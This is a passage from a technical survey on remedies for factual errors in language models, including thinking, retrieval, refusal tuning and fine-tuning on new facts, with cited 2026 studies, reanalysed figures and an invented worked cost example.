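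Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to recalled facts, but their figures for single answers suggest that computation contributes more. Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two datasets, and filler alone produced about 77% and 87% of the improvement. Recalled facts matter more when the model has up to 100 attempts and needs only one right answer, which is the measure they emphasise. But more varied guessing also raises scores on that measure, so an improvement there is weaker evidence of recall than an improvement in single answers.

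### How thinking can add errors

The facts that a model recalls while thinking may be false. Gekhman and colleagues had the same model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, check each fact by web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when every recalled fact was true, and 26.4% were right when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared thinking texts for the same question. They plotted the share of right answers after false facts against the share after only true ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86; a slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference.

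This evidence is weaker than it looks, because chance variation in the measured shares also flattens such a line. If the true shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each measured share came from ten thinking texts, the slope would be about 0.83 even if false facts did no harm. The analysis used at least ten texts per share, so the actual distortion was probably smaller. Harm from false facts remains plausible, but replacing a true fact with a false one in the same thinking text would test it better.

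Thinking also makes models fail on some facts they know without it, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. The recovery rates in the table leave out these losses, so they overstate the net benefit. On ScientistQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro also made slightly more errors with high thinking than with low, though the difference could be due to chance.

The extra computation is a more certain drawback. In the strongest models, thinking is necessary for only 10% to 20% of WikiProfile facts, but a model that always thinks uses more computation on every question. To think only when necessary, it would have to detect when it cannot recall a fact directly, which Calderon and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

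A developer can also sample several thinking texts and keep the more promising ones. In a simulation by Gekhman and colleagues, keeping only texts that mention specific facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%. Keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%, but the researchers checked the facts with web search, so the additional 1.1 points depend on outside information.

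## Remedies for missing knowledge and how to choose a remedy

Rewording a prompt, steering and thinking add no facts, so they can do little about a fact that the model never learned. A developer can instead let the model look the fact up, train the model to decline, or teach it the fact through further training.

### Looking the fact up

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

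*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect of search on 27 models, using questions about the video game Minecraft. The search covered the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, which contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about things the wiki documented only later, such as copper horse armor, so the right response was to admit not having the answer. One search, which returned five passages, raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 24.3% to 68.5%. It also raised the rate at which models admitted ignorance on the unanswerable ones from 17.1% to 56.4%.

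The search found the passage with the answer for 91.0% of the answerable questions. Accuracy was 68.5%, so missing passages can explain at most 9 of the 31.5 points lost. In most of the remaining failures, which include needless abstentions, the answer was in the prompt.

Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, let 11 models search up to five times per question on chemistry questions that required combining up to four facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 40.0% from memory to 87.7% with searching. The models also lost some answers they had given correctly from memory, 6.7% on average, with a range of 2.7% to 14.1% across models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 3.4% of its correct answers, so searching must have corrected about 82% of the questions it had missed. Some of the losses would probably occur on any second attempt, because a model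 that guesses right once may not do so again.

### How retrieved text does harm

The effect of retrieval depends on whether the model knows the answer and whether the search finds the right documents. *IRB* (2026) separates the four combinations and reports that no model was always right, even when both conditions were met.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found a case in which the harm outweighed the benefit. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without help. With retrieved passages, it got 8.0% of the other questions right but lost 51.2% of the answers it had known. The net change in accuracy was

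0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0 points.

When Pandey supplied a passage certain to contain the answer, the net change was only +4.2 points. This is an extreme case. The collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the ordinary search found the answer in its top five passages only 16.3% of the time. Pandey also required an exact match, so a correct answer in a new format would count as a loss.

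The instructions given with the passages can also do harm. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model under an instruction to answer only from the supplied text. The model abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but irrelevant passages. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages but "Not enough information" when the retrieved passages lacked the answer. A more permissive instruction does not always solve this. When Pandey told a 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped, its accuracy was 12.5%, compared with 12.0% under the stricter wording and 19.5% without passages.

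False documents are a greater danger because they can replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) examined only questions that a model had first answered correctly without retrieval, and found that misleading documents could override those answers. The resulting errors fit the definition of HK+, since the model had answered correctly before the documents were added to its prompt, and they occur on questions for which it did not need retrieval.

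Incomplete evidence may also mislead a model. In *Anchored Confabulation* (2026), models received one of the facts they needed to answer a three-step question. Without retrieved passages, adding this fact lowered a score for confident fabrication from 0.594 to 0.534, but the change was not statistically significant. With passages, the score peaked at 0.656 when the model had this one fact.

### Training the model to decline

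Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, asked 14 models, without search or thinking, 3,000 questions whose answers they expected the models not to know. GPT-4o mini abstained or hedged in 27.5% of its responses, the lowest share, and Claude 4.5 Haiku in 86.1%, the highest. Abstaining every time would not have been ideal, because a quarter of the questions concerned obscure but real facts, and the models answered 23.6% of these correctly without hedging.

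*Refusal tuning* is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline such questions. In an experiment by Cheang and colleagues, a model tuned on unassociated errors refused 82% of new ones, but it refused associated errors (28%) no more often than right answers (29.5%). Tuning on associated errors instead raised their refusal rate only to 33%. The researchers attribute the difference to the hidden states, where unassociated errors share a pattern that the model can learn to refuse and associated errors do not.

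Applying these rates to all 12,293 prompts in the dataset roughly shows the trade-off. The original model answered 3,506 correctly and 8,787 incorrectly. If training on unassociated errors does not change the answers that the model still gives, about 2,470 right answers and 2,340 wrong ones would remain. Accuracy on the questions it answers would rise from 29% to 51%, but the model would lose more than 1,000 right answers. Associated errors would make up 43% of all errors, up from 16%. Refusal is also a poor remedy for any of these errors that are HK+, since another prompt might have produced the right answer.

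Models that other developers trained to abstain show the same trade-off. Thakur and colleagues found that one of them, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that the trade-off arises because models judge their own knowledge poorly. They distinguish *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and average accuracy, from *discrimination*, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

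In the reviewed studies, confidence signals typically separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. In a simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that answers 25% of questions wrongly has to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut this error rate to 5%. If both error rates are percentages of all questions, as the figures suggest, the model would answer 36 of every 100 questions correctly and 5 wrongly, and decline the other 59. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of its right answers, and the loss of right answers only becomes negligible at 0.95 or more.

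The simulation shows the harm from weak discrimination, but it doesn't show that discrimination must stay weak, which Yona and colleagues conjecture. It also treats all errors alike, although probes detect unassociated errors much better than associated ones, so how much is lost by avoiding an error depends heavily on its kind.

Yona and colleagues propose that an uncertain model should answer but say how unsure it is. A clearly hedged wrong answer is not a hallucination under their definition or the one used here, because the model does not present it as true. They claim that only more knowledge can fix the remaining errors, in which the model is confident but wrong. This claim is too strong, because in certainty misalignment the model has already given the right answer under another prompt.

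### Teaching the missing facts

Researchers found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on the facts it lacks, seemingly the most direct remedy, can make it hallucinate about facts it already knows. In the later experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the model learned about 95% of 8,000 new facts, but its accuracy on known ones fell by about 15 percentage points.

If the model knew 100,000 facts of the same types and the loss affected them all equally, it would learn about 7,600 new facts and start to get about 15,000 known ones wrong. If the 15,000 are still stored in the model's parameters, as some may be, the training has replaced about 7,600 HK- errors with about 15,000 HK+ errors.

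Later work has reduced this damage. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts and kept a frozen copy. While the model learned the new facts, they penalised it for departing from the copy's output probabilities. This method, *self-distillation*, cut the loss of known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. In the example above, the model would lose about 2,000 facts instead of 15,000.

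If a developer wants to fine-tune a model for a task without teaching it any facts, Kaplan and colleagues suggest updating only the attention modules. When they did this, their model learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the known ones.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* traces part of the damage to models paying less attention to the person's name in a question after training on new facts about invented people. The damage was worst when every training fact of one type, such as university majors, was new, and accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Keeping some known facts of the same type in the training data made the decline much more gradual. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored attention to the name and substantially reduced the errors.

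Even without side effects, fine-tuning covers only the facts that a developer thinks to include. When a fact changes, the developer must retrain the model, whereas with a search collection the developer only has to add a new document.

### Choosing a remedy before the answer is known

In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) recommend matching the remedy to the cause of the error. This is difficult in a deployed system because the tests for HK+ and HK- require the right answer, and the system receives only the question.

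A remedy for one kind of error may worsen another. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Its error rate in mathematics fell from 95.0% to 89.1%. But it rose from 12.0% to 29.6% on questions about recent, private or invented things ("knowledge missing"), and from 43.2% to 67.0% on questions about facts that models tend to store wrongly or confuse ("knowledge error"). These two categories do not correspond to HK- and HK+, since a model that has stored only a falsehood would also count as HK-. Errors in following instructions also rose, from 35.3% to 61.9%, so the narrow training data may have made the model worse in general.

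The Minecraft experiment better isolates the effect of thinking because it compares the same model with thinking on and off. Without retrieval, thinking made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to admit ignorance and none more likely. Instead, these models more often denied that the unfamiliar item existed. Thinking can recover many facts that a model has encoded, but it also made some models worse at recognising when they lacked a fact.

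Most systems that choose between remedies decide only whether to search, which is called *adaptive retrieval*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two approaches. The system can search when the model's measured confidence falls below a threshold, or a developer can train the model to request a search. A system that uses a threshold never searches when the model is confidently wrong.

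Other systems use different signals:

- *To Retrieve or To Think?* (2026) compares the model's current reasoning with the text it has already gathered. If the reasoning goes far enough beyond that text, the system searches, and otherwise the model continues to think.
- *MetaRAG* (2026) compares the model's estimate of whether it can answer with what it does next. Training can then correct both unnecessary searches and missing ones.
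- *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) searches the model's own pretraining data and uses what it finds to decide whether to answer or refuse. In its tests on Pythia, output probabilities did not reliably separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

The last of these comes closest to testing for missing knowledge, but it requires access to the training data, and a model may fail to encode a fact that appears there.

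Reported gains from adaptive retrieval vary. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that letting a model decide when to search improved its results by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 6.4 on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems. Supplying fixed passages often made results worse. On questions that require four linked facts, the method in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) scored 6.3% higher than a competing method on F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer. Of its failures, 31% occurred when retrieved text arrived while the model was still exploring how to solve the problem, and 18% when the text contradicted sound reasoning.

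Models can also misjudge when to stop searching. Astaraki and colleagues studied chemistry questions that each model had failed even with all the right passages in the prompt. When GPT-5 answered these after a single search, it was right about 64% of the time, compared with about 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 stopped early about equally often on simple and complex questions, while Claude did so mostly on simple ones.

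Searching more can make models less likely to admit ignorance when the collection does not contain the answer. Thakur and colleagues let models judge whether the first five passages were sufficient and request up to two further searches. Accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%, but admissions of ignorance on unanswerable ones fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, at first correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After further searches, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The experiment does not show whether the extra text or the request to judge it caused the drop in admissions.

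### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 40 on facts it holds and 60 on facts it lacks. Thinking uses 1 unit of resources per question and corrects 50% of the first group and 5% of the second. Retrieval uses 4 units per question and corrects 80% of either group. A classifier assigns each error to one of the two groups and is right 80% of the time. The system uses thinking for errors that the classifier assigns to the first group, and retrieval for the rest.

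Of the 40 errors on facts the model holds, 32 go to thinking and 8 to retrieval. Of the other 60, 48 go to retrieval and 12 to thinking. The number corrected is

32 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.8 + 48 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.05 ≈ 61,

at a cost of 44 × 1 + 56 × 4 = 268 units. Retrieving for all 100 errors corrects 80 and costs 400. Even a perfect classifier would correct only 68, at a cost of 280, because retrieval works better than thinking on both groups. Routing by kind is therefore cheaper but less effective, and it is the better choice only if a corrected error is worth less than about 7 units.

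The result depends on how well retrieval works. If it corrected less than about 38% of errors, as it might on poorly documented subjects, routing would correct more errors than universal retrieval and still cost less.

A real system has no labels showing which answers are wrong, so it also applies remedies to right answers. Suppose the 100 errors occur among 400 questions and either remedy spoils 5% of right answers. A detector flags 70% of each kind of error and 20% of the right answers. The classifier treats flagged right answers like other facts the model holds.

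| Policy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve for all 400 questions | 80 | 15 | 65 | 1,600 |
| Retrieve only for flagged questions | 56 | 3 | 53 | 520 |
| Route flagged questions by kind | 43 | 3 | 40 | 284 |

Retrieving only for flagged questions saves 1,080 units and loses 12 right answers, or 90 units saved per answer lost. Routing by kind of error saves another 236 units and loses 13 more right answers, or about 18 units per answer lost. Most of the saving therefore comes from detecting likely errors rather than from telling the two kinds apart. The example overstates the detector's accuracy, since real detectors miss more of models' confident errors.

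### If the system searches for every question

The example supports an objection to sorting errors by cause. If a search usually finds the answer, it can correct an error whether or not the model holds the fact, so nobody has to diagnose the cause. The distinction between HK+ and HK- would then matter to researchers but little to developers.

One argument for answering from memory is that it is faster. In the chemistry experiment, GPT-4o generated an average of 9 tokens per question from memory and 449 when it searched repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which thinks before answering, generated 684 from memory and 3,525 with repeated search. But when Claude received all the right passages at once, it generated 552 tokens, fewer than from memory. These counts don't include the time spent searching and reading the passages.

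Another reply is that a model needs its own knowledge to combine facts. It has to work out what to search for, and it may never look for a second fact if it does not recognise the link to the first. The evidence for this is mixed. On ScientistQA, models made almost no errors once they had both scientists' profiles, so they hardly needed their own knowledge of the two people. The chemistry questions were harder to solve from supplied text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 73.9% correctly with all the right passages in the prompt, compared with 87.7% when it searched step by step. Having the facts in the prompt is therefore not always enough, but this result does not show that stored knowledge made the difference.

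A stronger reason, from Yona and colleagues, is that a model that can search does not have to store every fact but still has to decide what to trust when a document contradicts its memory. The document may be wrong if the model reliably knows the fact, but it is probably the better evidence if the model is only guessing. Models differ in how well they handle such cases. In the chemistry experiment, Mistral Large lost 14.1% of its correct answers from memory when it searched, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 2.7%.
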